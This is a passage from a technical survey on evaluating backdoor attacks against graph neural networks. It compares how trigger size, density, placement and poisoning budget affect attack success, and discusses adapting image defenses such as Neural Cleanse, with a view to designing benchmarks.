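Node-classification papers usually attach a three-node trigger to each victim and report the number of victims instead of a percentage. *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* labels about 10% of the nodes for training and takes its victims from the unlabeled ones, so each victim adds a label to the training set. Ten victims on Cora then make up 3.6% of the training labels, 40 on Pubmed make up 2.0%, 160 on Flickr 1.8%, and 565 on OGB-arxiv 3.2%. This share is a better unit for the budget than the number of victims, because the training loss sums over labels.

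SPEAR's minimum of five dimensions makes its trigger nearly 4% of the features on OGB-arxiv, about twice its nominal 2%.

No common scale makes all these sizes comparable. Counting changed values doesn't work, because a three-node trigger sets far more values than SPEAR changes, yet neither kind of attack is clearly stronger when no defense is used. Measuring how far each trigger shifts a node's representation in a clean model works for both families, but it leaves out what the GNN learns from the victims. Comparing the attacker's effort would require deciding how many profile edits equal the effort of creating one account.

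It's more practical to sweep each attack in its own unit and compare the results on a shared scale. For example, a benchmark can plot ASR against the loss of clean accuracy, or against the share of victims that a fixed detector finds. Readers can then see which attack reaches a higher ASR for the same accuracy loss or detection rate.

### Why larger triggers are stronger

In the running example, $v$ has two ordinary neighbors. Attaching $k$ trigger nodes with the mild features $(0,\ 2)$ gives

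$$\frac{(2.7,\ 0.3 + 2k)}{3 + k}.$$

One trigger node gives about $(0.68,\ 0.58)$, which leaves the prediction at class A, and two give $(0.54,\ 0.86)$, which flips it. If $v$ has 20 ordinary neighbors, flipping it takes eight trigger nodes. A curve of ASR against trigger size therefore partly reflects how many neighbors the test nodes have. Nodes with few neighbors flip first, so those left for larger triggers to flip are mostly well connected. Learned attacks need fewer trigger nodes because they can choose stronger features, but adding nodes should also help them less and less as the remaining targets have more neighbors.

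How a trigger is connected matters as much as how many nodes it has, since a learned trigger may join the victim node $v$ by one edge or by several. The next table gives the total weight of the trigger's features in $v$'s representation after two layers of plain averaging, when $v$ has two ordinary neighbors that have no other edges.

| Trigger nodes | One node joined to $v$, the rest joined to that node | All nodes joined to $v$ and to each other |
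|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.60 |

Increasing the trigger from one node to five raises the weight by less than half if only one trigger node connects to the victim, but more than triples it if all of them do. A benchmark should therefore record how many trigger nodes connect directly to the victim, along with the nominal trigger size.

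### Results for trigger size

Yang and colleagues ran DPGBA on Cora with different trigger sizes and numbers of victims. All the figures are for models without a defense.

| Victims | Trigger nodes | ASR | Triggered nodes that resist | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 74.81% | 25.19% | 82.96% |
| 10 | 2 | 86.17% | 13.83% | 82.67% |
| 10 | 3 | 92.44% | 7.56% | 82.00% |
| 10 | 4 | 95.48% | 4.52% | 80.47% |
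| 10 | 5 | 97.30% | 2.70% | 79.26% |
| 20 | 3 | 96.61% | 3.39% | 80.74% |
| 40 | 3 | 94.70% | 5.30% | 80.67% |
| 80 | 3 | 97.39% | 2.61% | 80.00% |
| 160 | 3 | 98.70% | 1.30% | 78.12% |

Each added trigger node removes between 40% and 45% of the remaining failures. The gain in ASR shrinks from 11 points for the second node to 2 for the fifth because fewer failures remain as ASR approaches 100%.

Differences of one or two percentage points in this table mean little. With the same three-node trigger and ten victims, DPGBA scores 94.35% in Yang and colleagues' main comparison but 92.44% here. The dip at 40 victims therefore also looks like noise.

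UGBA gains much less from a larger trigger. On OGB-arxiv, its ASR was 83.0% with one trigger node, then 98.9%, 98.8%, 98.9% and 97.8% with two to five. *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* describes this as an increase with trigger size, but the only sizable increase is from one node to two. When the defender deleted the edges between the least similar nodes and discarded those nodes' labels, the ASR rose from 65.2% with one node to 95.1% with three, then fell to 89.0% with five. The fall may occur because a larger trigger has more edges that must stay above the similarity threshold.

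Yang and colleagues report that UGBA effectively uses a single trigger node per victim on OGB-arxiv and Pubmed, regardless of the nominal trigger size. This would explain the plateau, but not the jump from one node to two.

The trigger size at which an attack levels off also depends on its other constraints. Yang and colleagues repeated the sweep on versions of DPGBA and UGBA that poison only nodes already in the target class, so the labels stay true. With ten victim nodes, DPGBA rose from 53.74% with one trigger node, a size that matters for evading defenses, to 94.26% with three and 97.65% with five. Keeping the true labels weakened DPGBA at one trigger node but not at three or more, so a comparison at a single size could mislead readers about whether it depends on false labels. UGBA stayed between 92% and 95% at every size. A version with the stealth objectives of both attacks rose from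 21.57% at one node to 67.74% at three, but reached only 70.52% at five.

Liu and Li (2025), in *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers*, tested triggers of three to seven nodes on Cora and found that ASR rose with trigger size and leveled off at five nodes. Their attack, CP-GBA, is designed to work even if the victim model doesn't use standard supervised training. The attacker samples subgraphs around target-class nodes, clusters them and keeps a pool of representative ones. The attacker then optimizes the pool and gives each victim node the trigger most similar to it. Liu and Li conclude that five nodes are enough to capture what is typical of the target class.

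The leveling off could also be a ceiling effect, since CP-GBA averages an ASR of 96% on Cora in the main comparison. Larger triggers may also depend less on the backdoor. CP-GBA's triggers start out as real target-class neighborhoods, and on a homophilous graph, enough such neighbors could change a clean GNN's prediction too. Five trigger nodes attached directly to an average Cora node would make up half of its neighborhood, counting the node itself. A benchmark that varies trigger size should therefore also test a clean model at every size and subtract this effect.

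Liu and Li also varied the "trigger count" from 20 to 100 and found almost no change in ASR. This count is the number of different triggers in the pool, so the result doesn't show how many victims the attack needs.

For graph classification, Zhang and colleagues found that SBA's ASR increased with trigger size on all three datasets. On Twitter, it rose from 0.82 with a trigger 20% of the average graph's size to 0.90 with one of 30%. With 245 test graphs outside the target class, this difference is about 2.6 times its standard error, so it's probably not due to chance.

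### Results for density

As trigger size increases at a fixed density, the number of edges grows much faster than the number of nodes, because the number of node pairs grows with the square of the size. On Twitter, increasing the size from 20% to 30% takes the trigger from 13 nodes to 19 and from about 62 edges to about 137. To isolate the effect of size, an attacker would have to lower the density at the same time.

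Zhang and colleagues found that ASR also increases with density. Density is unusual among the settings because raising it costs the attacker almost no extra edits. Suppose the trigger has density $\rho$ and the chosen nodes previously had density $q$. The expected share of pairs that change is

$$\rho(1 - q) + (1 - \rho)\,q.$$

On Twitter, $q$ is about 0.52, so the trigger changes about half of the 78 pairs whether its density $\rho$ is 0.4, 0.8 or 1. The density affects only the balance between added and deleted edges. The trigger adds a net of just over 20 edges at $\rho = 0.8$ and none at $\rho = 0.52$, although it changes about as many pairs in both cases.

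However, denser triggers are easier to find. Zhang and colleagues avoid fully connected triggers because a defender could search for them. Density is also hard to adjust on the smallest graphs, because a three-node trigger with at least one edge can only have a density of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A nominal density of 0.8 is therefore only an average over many draws.

### Results for the number of victims

A weak trigger needs more consistent training examples than a strong one before the network relies on it. *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* tested this on OGB-arxiv with three-node triggers against GraphSAGE:

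| Victims | 80 | 240 | 400 | 800 | 2,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBA-Samp | 0.06% | 1.7% | 10.8% | 34.5% | 75.5% |
| SBA-Gen | 0.08% | 18.1% | 32.1% | 54.3% | 85.9% |
| GTA | 37.4% | 62.4% | 72.4% | 82.7% | 94.8% |

Linear interpolation between these points gives an ASR of 50% at about 160 victims for GTA, 720 for SBA-Gen and 1,400 for SBA-Samp. By this estimate, GTA needs about a ninth as many victims as SBA-Samp. This ratio compares the two attacks better than the ASR gap at any single number of victims, because the gap is 37 points at 80 victims, 62 at 400 and 19 at 2,400.

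Poisoning more nodes doesn't help an attack if the defense destroys its trigger. In the same paper's tests with 80 to 480 poisoned nodes, the success rates of SBA and GTA stayed near zero at every budget when the defender pruned edges between dissimilar nodes and discarded those nodes' labels. UGBA still worked under this defense. With no defense, its lead over the other attacks was largest at the smallest budgets.

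On Cora, ten victim nodes were enough for the model to learn most of the association between DPGBA's trigger and the target class. Increasing the number of victims to 160 raised ASR by only 6.3 points, from 92.44% to 98.70%, while adding two nodes to a three-node trigger raised it by 4.9 points.

### The cost in clean accuracy

In Yang and colleagues' sweep, clean accuracy fell from 82.96% to 79.26% as the trigger grew from one node to five, and from 82.00% to 78.12% as the number of victims grew from 10 to 160, probably for different reasons.

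Extra victims shift the training labels toward the target class. If Yang and colleagues labeled the usual 10% of nodes, Cora has about 271 clean training labels, or 39 per class if classes were equal in size. With 160 victims, the target class would have about 199 of 431 labels, or 46%. A model trained on this data should predict the target class more often even without a trigger, which lowers clean accuracy and inflates ASR.

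Zhang and colleagues measured this inflation for SBA at its default budget. On trigger-free test graphs from outside the target class, the backdoored model predicted the target class more often than the clean model did. The rate rose from 0.40 to 0.45 on Bitcoin, from 0.19 to 0.28 on Twitter and from 0.25 to 0.37 on COLLAB. A budget sweep should report this rate at every step, because part of a rising ASR may come from a general bias toward the target class.

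The effect of trigger size is harder to explain by changes to the training graph. Ten five-node triggers add 50 nodes and ten victims' labels to that graph, yet clean accuracy was slightly lower than with 80 three-node triggers, which add 240 nodes and 80 victims' labels. A likelier cause is the trigger nodes added to the test graph. Attaching five to each of about 271 test nodes adds about 1,355 nodes to a test set of 542, and two layers of message passing carry their features into the untriggered half of the test set.

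Another experiment by Yang and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained a model on a clean graph and tested it on a graph with triggers from a version of DPGBA designed with their defense in mind. Its clean accuracy was only 66.15%. Since the model never saw a poisoned example, the triggers in the test graph must have caused the loss. A trigger-free copy of the test graph is therefore especially important when testing the largest trigger sizes.

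### Saturation and the choice of grid

An attack is saturated when its ASR is so close to 100% that a stronger attack could hardly score higher. Suppose attack B's odds of success are twice attack A's. If A succeeds on 50% of test nodes, B succeeds on 67%, and a test with 240 nodes will usually show the difference. If A succeeds on 98%, B succeeds on 99%, and the gap is smaller than the sampling error.

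Published defaults are often in the saturated range. With 160 victims on OGB-arxiv, *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* reports 96.6% for UGBA and 75.0% for GTA, a lead of 21.6 points. Zhang and Dai used 565 victims on the same graph and the same three architectures, and UGBA led by only 5.7 points (98.2% to 92.5%). The second comparison alone could understate the benefit of choosing victims carefully.

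A grid should start low enough that every attack fails somewhere and extend far enough that most of them succeed. For node classification, trigger sizes of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 nodes and the following numbers of victims would do this:

| Victims per 100 clean labels | Cora | Pubmed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 45 | 85 |
| 1 | 3 | 20 | 89 | 169 |
| 2 | 5 | 39 | 179 | 339 |
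| 4 | 11 | 79 | 357 | 677 |
| 8 | 22 | 158 | 714 | 1,355 |

The usual budgets are about 2 to 4 victims per 100 clean labels, and the last row on OGB-arxiv is close to the point where SBA-Samp reaches 50%. All 25 combinations are worth running because a strong trigger can make up for few victims, which a one-factor sweep would miss. With five repetitions, DPGBA would need 125 trained generators per graph, which would take about 14 hours at the 392 seconds each that Ding and colleagues measured on Pubmed. Each generator can be used against several target architectures.

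For SPEAR, trigger size could vary from a quarter of the default number of dimensions to four times the default, and the results should also include the average size of the change. For SBA on whole graphs, trigger sizes of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%, densities of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and poisoning rates of 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% would cover the useful range. The 5% size matters because the largest trigger that Zhang and colleagues' own defense provably withstands is below 10% of the average Twitter graph. Bitcoin is too small to test different trigger sizes.

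Every attack needs retuning at each combination of trigger size and poisoning budget, because settings chosen for one budget may work poorly at another. Each attack can then be summarized by its full curves, along with the smallest trigger and the smallest number of victims that reach an ASR of 50%. On graphs where a clean model often predicts the target class, the 50% threshold should apply to the corrected success rate.

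Defenses should be tested on the same grid, including the weakest attack settings. Yang and colleagues report that under UGBA, the defense RIGBD left an ASR of 0.44% with 40 victims but 92.44% with 10. They also changed a pruning threshold between the two runs, so the number of victims may not be the only cause of the difference. Separating the two effects would require changing one setting at a time.

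## Varying where the trigger goes and which graph receives it

After fixing a trigger's size and shape, an attacker still has to choose where in the host graph to put it, and this choice can matter more than the size. On the Twitter graphs, SBA's ASR ranged from 0.28 to 0.82 depending only on which 13 nodes the attacker rewired. On other datasets, the choice of nodes made almost no difference.

### Random, highest-degree, lowest-degree and densest positions

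Zhang and colleagues kept SBA's default trigger and tried four ways of choosing which nodes to overwrite: at random, by highest degree, by lowest degree, and by finding the most densely connected set of the trigger's size.

| Position | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Highest degree | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Lowest degree | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Densest set | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.76 |

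The differences on Bitcoin and COLLAB are about the size of the sampling error, but those on Twitter are much larger. Clean accuracy varied by at most three points within each dataset.

Placing the trigger at the densest position in Twitter graphs nearly removes the backdoor. The attack success rate there is 28%, but a clean model already put 24% of randomly triggered Twitter graphs in the target class. The corrected success rate is therefore about 5% if the clean model behaves similarly at the densest position. The densest 13 nodes in a Twitter graph probably have links between most pairs already. Writing a trigger with density 0.8 over them leaves a dense patch much like those in clean graphs, so the GNN has little to learn from.

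The lowest-degree result needs a different explanation, because there the trigger adds many links. Each node's only feature is its degree, and the average Twitter node has about 32 links. The trigger gives each low-degree node about ten links to the other trigger nodes, which may make its degree more typical. Neither explanation accounts for COLLAB, which is about as dense as Twitter but shows no effect. Zhang and colleagues conclude that random placement is the most stable choice, but they don't report how much results vary across training runs, so a benchmark should repeat the Twitter comparison.

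### Placing subgraph triggers with GNNExplainer

GNNExplainer is a tool that estimates which parts of a graph a trained GNN relied on for a prediction. It gives each edge a weight $m_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, scales the edges by these weights, and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to minimize

$$-\log p\big(\hat{y} \mid M \odot A,\ X\big) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} m_{ij},$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the GNN's original prediction and $M \odot A$ is the adjacency matrix with each entry multiplied by its weight. The first term keeps the prediction likely and the second pushes the weights toward zero, so only the edges that the prediction needs keep high weights. The tool can weight feature dimensions in the same way.

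*Explainability-based Backdoor Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks* uses the resulting importance scores to place SBA-style triggers in whole graphs. The attacker overwrites the most important nodes, the least important ones or random ones. The trigger covers 20% of the average graph's nodes, and the attacker poisons 5% of the training graphs. The datasets are Mutagenicity, with 4,337 molecules, and facebook_ct1, with 995 graphs of Facebook activity.

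| Dataset and GNN | Random | Most important | Least important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity, GIN | 98.24% | 93.66% | 97.69% |
| Mutagenicity, GraphSAGE | 79.73% | 73.55% | 82.24% |
| facebook_ct1, GIN | 100% | 95.35% | 100% |
| facebook_ct1, GraphSAGE | 64.23% | 67.22% | 69.57% |

Placing the trigger on the most important nodes worked worse than placing it on random nodes in three of the four rows. On Mutagenicity, with about 800 test graphs outside the target class, the gaps of 4.6 and 6.2 points are larger than sampling error. The paper suggests that overwriting the most important part removes the pattern that separates the classes, so the GNN has less capacity left for the trigger. Placing the trigger on the least important nodes worked about as well as random placement. Its 5.3-point lead on facebook_ct1 is roughly one standard error, given about 166 test graphs.

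An attacker who only contributes training graphs would have to train a surrogate to compute these scores.

### Motif-Backdoor and structurally important positions

Zheng, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Motif-Backdoor*, recommend the opposite placement. A motif is a small subgraph that recurs in a network more often than chance would predict. Their attacker considers the eight connected shapes with three or four nodes and prefers one that is absent from the data as the trigger. The attacker then chooses its position in three steps:

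1. Rank the nodes by degree and keep the top $k$ as candidates.
2. Remove each candidate $r$ in turn and record how much the output of a surrogate $F$ changes, $s_r = |F(G \setminus r) - F(G)|$.
3. Overwrite the candidates with the largest $s_r$.

The surrogate is a GCN trained to copy the target model's confidence scores, so this attacker has to query a trained target model. *GRAFT* (2026), an attack on GNNs used in hardware security, also ranks by degree and then drops nodes.

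On PROTEINS, a set of 1,113 protein graphs, Motif-Backdoor reached an ASR of 88.59% against a GCN, compared with 73.16% for GTA. Motif-R, a variant that puts the same kind of motif trigger on random nodes, reached 71.92%, so the motif's shape alone gave no advantage over GTA, and choosing where to place it added about 17 points. The table shows the ASR with random placement (Motif-R), then with the chosen placement (Motif-Backdoor).

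| Dataset | GCN | SAGPool | GIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | 71.92% → 88.59% | 67.78% → 71.35% | 70.30% → 89.08% |
| AIDS | 92.69% → 96.87% | 65.42% → 65.89% | 98.75% → 99.75% |
| NCI1 | 96.12% → 98.26% | 88.01% → 97.63% | 97.71% → 99.72% |
| DBLP_v1 | 31.62% → 64.57% | 70.11% → 71.28% | 70.74% → 72.78% |

AIDS and NCI1 contain small molecules, and DBLP_v1 has graphs built from computer-science publications. SAGPool is a GNN that discards some nodes before it classifies the graph. The chosen placement scored higher in all 12 cases, but by more than five points in only four of them. (The running text of the paper assigns some of these figures to the wrong dataset, so the table follows the authors' results table.)

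Shape can matter as much as position. In a separate test on DBLP_v1 with a GCN, Zheng and colleagues placed each of the eight shapes at random, and the best one reached 67.46%, slightly more than the full attack and over twice the rate for Motif-R. If the two tests used the same settings, the attacker's rule for choosing a shape led to a poor choice, and the careful placement only compensated for that.

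### Why the two findings disagree

Important nodes are a good trigger position in one study and a bad one in the other, and neither trigger shape nor the way of measuring importance explains the disagreement. Zheng and colleagues also ran the 2021 study's most-important-nodes attack, which uses a random subgraph as its trigger. It beat SBA's random placement in 10 of 12 cases, by eight points on average. Both studies used GNNExplainer to measure importance for this attack.

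The datasets alone are a weak explanation. NCI1 and Mutagenicity both contain small molecules with about 30 atoms, yet with GIN, placing the trigger on the most important nodes was 20 points better than placing it on random nodes on NCI1 and 4.6 points worse on Mutagenicity.

Trigger size is a more plausible cause. Zheng and colleagues allow at most four nodes, while 20% of an average Mutagenicity graph is six or seven nodes and 20% of an average facebook_ct1 graph is about 19. A small trigger may need an influential position to affect the prediction. A larger trigger is strong enough anywhere, and overwriting that many important nodes destroys more of the information the GNN needs to tell the classes apart. The poisoning rates also differ, at 10% for Zheng and colleagues and 5% for the 2021 study. The 2021 study varied the trigger size from 5% to 20% of the average graph at that fixed poisoning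 rate, and ASR rose with size for all three placements, but the paper doesn't discuss whether the ranking of the placements changes with size.

Some of the gain from important positions may not come from the backdoor. All four of Zheng and colleagues' datasets have two classes, so every non-target graph that the model misclassifies counts as a success for the attacker. Overwriting the nodes that a prediction depends on should cause such mistakes even in a clean model. The paper compares ASRs without a clean-model baseline, so the 17-point gain on PROTEINS could come partly from ordinary damage to the graph.

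A benchmark could settle much of this by placing four-node and 20% triggers at random nodes, the most important nodes and the least important nodes in the same datasets, with a clean-model baseline for each position. Zheng and colleagues didn't test the least important nodes.

### Attached triggers and scattered edges

A trigger's position should matter less when the whole graph is classified, because pooling includes the trigger's nodes wherever they connect. Khan and colleagues tested this on Reddit-12k with five ways of choosing the node that receives the trigger: random, highest or lowest degree, and highest or lowest similarity. The four non-random choices gave attack success rates between 97.75% and 99.42% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 to 3 percentage points.

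For random placement, they report an ASR above 99.89% and an accuracy loss of 0.75 points, and they conclude that it is the best strategy. Those two figures match their CIFAR-10 results. Their main Reddit-12k results for random placement are an ASR of 98.72% to 99.64% and an accuracy loss of 0.50 points. By these figures, position has almost no effect on ASR, although random placement still seems to reduce clean accuracy by about two points less than other placements.

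In some attacks, the trigger's position can't be varied separately from the trigger itself. In *Transferable Graph Backdoor Attack*, the trigger is a set of changes to individual edges, which the attacker chooses using a gradient score from a surrogate GCN. The nearest equivalent of random placement is to change the same number of edges at random.

### Feature triggers on important or unimportant dimensions

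A feature trigger's position is the set of feature dimensions that the attacker overwrites. Xu and colleagues ran GNNExplainer on a clean model to rank each node's feature dimensions, then wrote the trigger into either the most or the least important 5% (about 72 dimensions on Cora and 185 on Citeseer). They poisoned 10% of the labeled training nodes and averaged the results over 10 runs.

| Graph and GNN | Most important dimensions | Least important dimensions |
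|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 90.08% | 98.65% |
| Cora, GAT | 97.91% | 99.89% |
| Citeseer, GCN | 97.70% | 98.96% |
| Citeseer, GAT | 98.54% | 99.88% |

The least important dimensions worked better every time, but the gap was large only for the GCN on Cora. Clean accuracy fell by less than one point in all eight cases. The comparison did not include random dimensions. In the 2021 study, which ranked dimensions with a different tool, the ASRs on Cora were 84.11% for the most important dimensions, 84.22% for the least important and 86.01% for random ones.

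Xu and colleagues explain their result by checking whether the backdoored model relies on the trigger's dimensions. Let $T$ be the set of $n$ dimensions that hold a node's trigger, and let $P$ be the $n$ dimensions that GNNExplainer ranks highest when it explains the backdoored model's prediction for that node. The recall is

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|T \cap P|}{n}.$$

If 60 of a node's 72 trigger dimensions are among the new top 72, its recall is 0.83. Nodes that the attack flipped generally had much higher recall than those it did not, and the least-important strategy left fewer nodes with low recall.

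The GCN on Cora was an exception because even the nodes that resisted had high recall when the trigger was in the most important dimensions. Xu and colleagues suspected that the model was still using those dimensions as evidence for the original class. To check, they doubled the number of dimensions in both sets. Recall fell by about half for the flipped nodes, as expected if the model had recognized only the $n$ trigger dimensions, but it stayed high for the nodes that resisted, all of which also kept their original class.

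There may also be a simpler cause. If the trigger writes a 1 into each dimension, as in the 2021 attack, it changes nothing where the document already contains the word. An average Cora document has 18 words, which are probably among its most important features, so up to a quarter of the trigger could have no effect. The least important dimensions should nearly all be zeros, which the trigger would change. A benchmark should therefore report how many entries a trigger changes as well as how many it covers.

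The recall figures also weaken the 2021 study's claim that triggers are harder to detect in unimportant positions. Features that were unimportant to the clean model became important to the backdoored one, so a defender might find them by running GNNExplainer on the backdoored model.

SPEAR picks the most important feature dimensions, which work better than random ones. This seems to contradict Xu and colleagues, but they choose dimensions separately for each node, while SPEAR uses the same dimensions for every victim and learns the values. Dong and colleagues also use GNNExplainer to choose trigger features by importance. A benchmark could test shared and per-node dimensions with each importance ranking to see which difference matters.

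### Density of the host graph

Zhang and colleagues deleted random edges from the Twitter graphs to produce versions with average densities from 0.1 to 0.5, and attacked each version with a 13-node trigger of density 0.3. ASR fell as the graphs became denser, but it also had a local minimum at 0.3, the trigger's own density. They say this minimum occurs because the GNN can't easily distinguish the trigger from other subgraphs of equal density.

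The overall decline probably has to do with the trigger nodes' other neighbors, because if only the difference in density mattered, hosts with densities of 0.1 and 0.5 would be equally easy to attack. Each trigger node has about 3.6 links inside the trigger and could link to about 50 nodes outside it. At a host density of 0.1, it has about five outside links, so the trigger supplies 42% of its neighbors. At 0.5, the trigger supplies only 13%.

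Thinning the graphs may also have made them harder to classify, and on a two-class dataset a less accurate model gives a higher ASR. The experiment needs a clean-model baseline at each density to rule this out.

Zheng and colleagues' results also suggest that triggers work best when they stand out from the host graph. NCI1 molecules have a density of about 0.08 and contain no triangles, so a dense four-node trigger stands out. DBLP_v1 graphs have a density of about 0.4, and the average target-class graph already contains about 19 complete four-node subgraphs. The attack success rate was at least 97% on NCI1 and at most 73% on DBLP_v1. Zheng and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the larger number of clean graphs in DBLP_v1, but they poisoned 10% of the training graphs on every dataset, so the ratio of clean to poisoned graphs was the same.

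Host graphs without node features are a special case. On Reddit-12k, where the only features come from node degrees, Khan and colleagues found that larger triggers need lower densities. Triggers covering 20% of the graph worked best at densities of 2% to 10%, and those covering 5% at 10% to 20%. The attack's three triggers have different target classes, but at a density of 100% they would all be the same complete subgraph, so no model could distinguish them. On CIFAR-10, where each trigger also has its own random node features, complete subgraphs reached 99.92%. Sparse triggers may therefore not be best on Reddit-12k for an attack with a single target.

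### Degree and homophily in node classification

In node classification, the host is the neighborhood of the triggered node. Ngo and colleagues measured how much its size affects ordinary adversarial attacks. On Cora, the attacks caused misclassification of nearly 90% of nodes with one neighbor and almost none with 14 or 15. On Citeseer, the misclassification rate fell from 84% at one neighbor to nearly zero at 14.

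Backdoors may depend less on degree, because training teaches the model to respond to the trigger. The high ASRs on OGB-arxiv may be weak evidence for this. The average node there has about 14 neighbors, but the average test node keeps fewer than three if the protocol drops the edges between the training graph and the test nodes. A benchmark should group test nodes by the number of neighbors they have after the split, and should do so on a large graph, since Cora's 271 triggered nodes probably include only a few with more than 14.

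Homophily could change which kind of trigger works better. When a node's neighbors are a poor guide to its class, a GNN does better by giving more weight to the node's own features. Suppose the representation of $v$ is

$$h_v = \alpha\, x_v + (1 - \alpha)\, \bar{x}_{N(v)},$$

where $\bar{x}_{N(v)}$ is the average of its neighbors' features. In the running example, attaching three trigger nodes with features $(0,\ 2)$ flips the prediction only if $\alpha$ is below 0.48. Raising $v$'s own second feature to 10 flips it whenever $\alpha$ is above 0.07. On a heterophilous graph, where connected nodes often have different labels, feature triggers should therefore have an advantage over attached subgraphs if the GNN can weight a node's own features separately.

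The usual datasets can't test this prediction well. Pan and colleagues ran four attacks without a defense on Cora, where clean nodes' average feature-based homophily is 0.18, and on OGB-arxiv, where it is above 0.8. Every ASR was above 92%, too close to saturation for homophily to show an effect. Adding Squirrel or Chameleon and using small poisoning budgets would test the prediction better.

### GNN architecture

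Zhang and colleagues found almost the same ASR on Twitter with three architectures. It was 0.82 for GIN, 0.81 for SAGPool and 0.84 for HGP-SL, and the last two both pool selected nodes. Khan and colleagues' attached triggers reached an ASR above 99.7% on CIFAR-10 with GCN, GAT, GraphSAGE and GIN, which is too close to 100% for the test to show a difference between architectures.

Results for weaker triggers vary widely between models. On AIDS, SBA's small random triggers reached 94.50% against GIN, 49.38% against GCN and 38.24% against SAGPool. In the 2021 study, random placement on Mutagenicity gave 98.24% against GIN but 79.73% against GraphSAGE. GIN adds up its neighbors' vectors, while GCN and the common form of GraphSAGE average them in some way. A sum grows with the number of neighbors, so GIN can more easily detect the extra links a trigger gives a node.

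Zheng and colleagues suggest that SAGPool resists their attack because it may discard the trigger's nodes. This fits their results on AIDS and PROTEINS, but on DBLP_v1 the attack did better against SAGPool (71.28%) than against GCN (64.57%). Whether SAGPool discards a trigger probably depends on the trigger's position, and a benchmark can check this by recording how many trigger nodes remain after pooling.

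### What a benchmark should cover

| Setting | Positions | Host graphs | GNNs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole graphs, overwriting | Random, highest degree, lowest degree, densest, most important, least important | Twitter (dense, degree features), NCI1 (sparse molecules), DBLP_v1 (small and dense), Reddit-12k (large, sparse, no features) | GCN, GIN, SAGPool |
| Whole graphs, attaching | Random, highest degree | The same four | GCN, GIN, SAGPool |
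| Single nodes, attaching | Test nodes grouped by degree | Cora, OGB-arxiv, Flickr, and Squirrel or Chameleon | GCN, GraphSAGE, GAT |
| Single nodes, feature trigger | Random, most important and least important dimensions | The same as for attaching | GCN, GraphSAGE, GAT |

Each row should change only the trigger's position, keeping its shape and size fixed, and every position needs its own clean-model baseline. The importance scores should come from a surrogate model, so that all attackers have the same access to the target model.

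An attacker may not control the trigger's position equally well during training and testing. For example, a fake account can change its own links but usually not the links among its followers. A benchmark should therefore also train with triggers at random positions and test with triggers at each of the other positions.

With five repetitions, the overwriting row alone requires 360 training runs per attack. Each attack in the 2021 study took about 13 to 17 minutes on a laptop processor, so these runs would take three to four days on similar hardware, and probably longer because the Reddit graphs are much larger.

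## Testing defenses borrowed from image classification

Researchers have studied backdoor defenses for images longer than for graphs, so a benchmark can start by adapting the image methods. Papers on graph backdoors often argue that these methods are poorly suited to graphs. Some support this with experiments, while others only give reasons, not all of which are sound.

### How trigger inversion works on images

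Trigger inversion reconstructs a possible trigger from a trained model. The best-known method is Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019. The defender takes some clean images $x$ and, for each class $y$, looks for the smallest patch that makes the model assign all of them to $y$:

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\ \sum_{x} \ell\Big(f\big((1-m)\odot x + m\odot \Delta\big),\ y\Big) + \lambda \sum_i |m_i| .$$

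The pattern $\Delta$ is an image, and the mask $m$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel position $i$. Where the mask is 0, the original pixel stays, and where it is 1, the pattern replaces it. The first term of the objective pushes the patched images into class $y$, and the second keeps the mask small. Both $m$ and $\Delta$ are continuous, so gradient descent can find them.

A backdoor gives the target class a shortcut, so its mask should be unusually small. If $c_y$ is the size of the mask for class $y$, Neural Cleanse computes

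$$a_y = \frac{|c_y - \text{med}(c)|}{1.4826 \cdot \text{med}_k\,|c_k - \text{med}(c)|}$$

and flags a class when its mask is smaller than the median and $a_y$ is above 2. Suppose ten classes need masks of size 20, 80, 90, 95, 100, 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120. The median is 100 and the median distance from it is 10, so the first class scores 5.4 and the second 1.35. Only the first looks backdoored.

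### What changes on a graph

The same mask works for every image because pixel positions match across images. Node 3 in one graph does not correspond to node 3 in another, which may have fewer than three nodes, so the same mask cannot be reused across graphs. A defender can instead search for a small subgraph and choose where to place it in each graph, but this makes the search slower.

In node classification the problem mostly disappears, because the defender can attach one candidate subgraph to every node, as attackers do. Feature triggers suit Neural Cleanse even better, because each feature stands for the same word in every Cora document, so the defender could run it with a mask over the 1,433 words. SPEAR changes the same dimensions for every victim, so a mask might find them even though the values differ from node to node. The fixed-value trigger on Cora may be harder to spot because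 it adds about 143 words. A clean model may need fewer than that to change its prediction, and then the target class wouldn't stand out.

Edges are binary, so a gradient step can't change one slightly. A defender can instead give each edge a weight between 0 and 1, as GNNExplainer does, and round the weights at the end. A benchmark should measure how much rounding weakens the trigger. The number of possible triggers doesn't by itself rule out this search. A trigger of 13 labeled nodes has 78 node pairs and therefore $2^{78}$, or about $3 \times 10^{23}$, possible edge patterns. A color patch of $3 \times 3$ pixels has far more possible values, $2^{216}$ or about $10^{65}$, and Neural Cleanse searches them without trying each one.

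The outlier test also fails on datasets with two classes, such as Bitcoin, Twitter, AIDS, NCI1 and PROTEINS. With two classes, the median lies halfway between the two mask sizes, so both classes score $1/1.4826 \approx 0.67$ and the test can never flag either one. An image classifier with two classes would fail the same way, so the problem comes from the datasets that researchers happen to use.

Attacks such as GTA make a different trigger for each input, and there may be no single pattern that works for all inputs. Zhang and colleagues cite an image attack with varying triggers that got past Neural Cleanse, so this problem isn't specific to graphs.

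### Neural Cleanse on molecules

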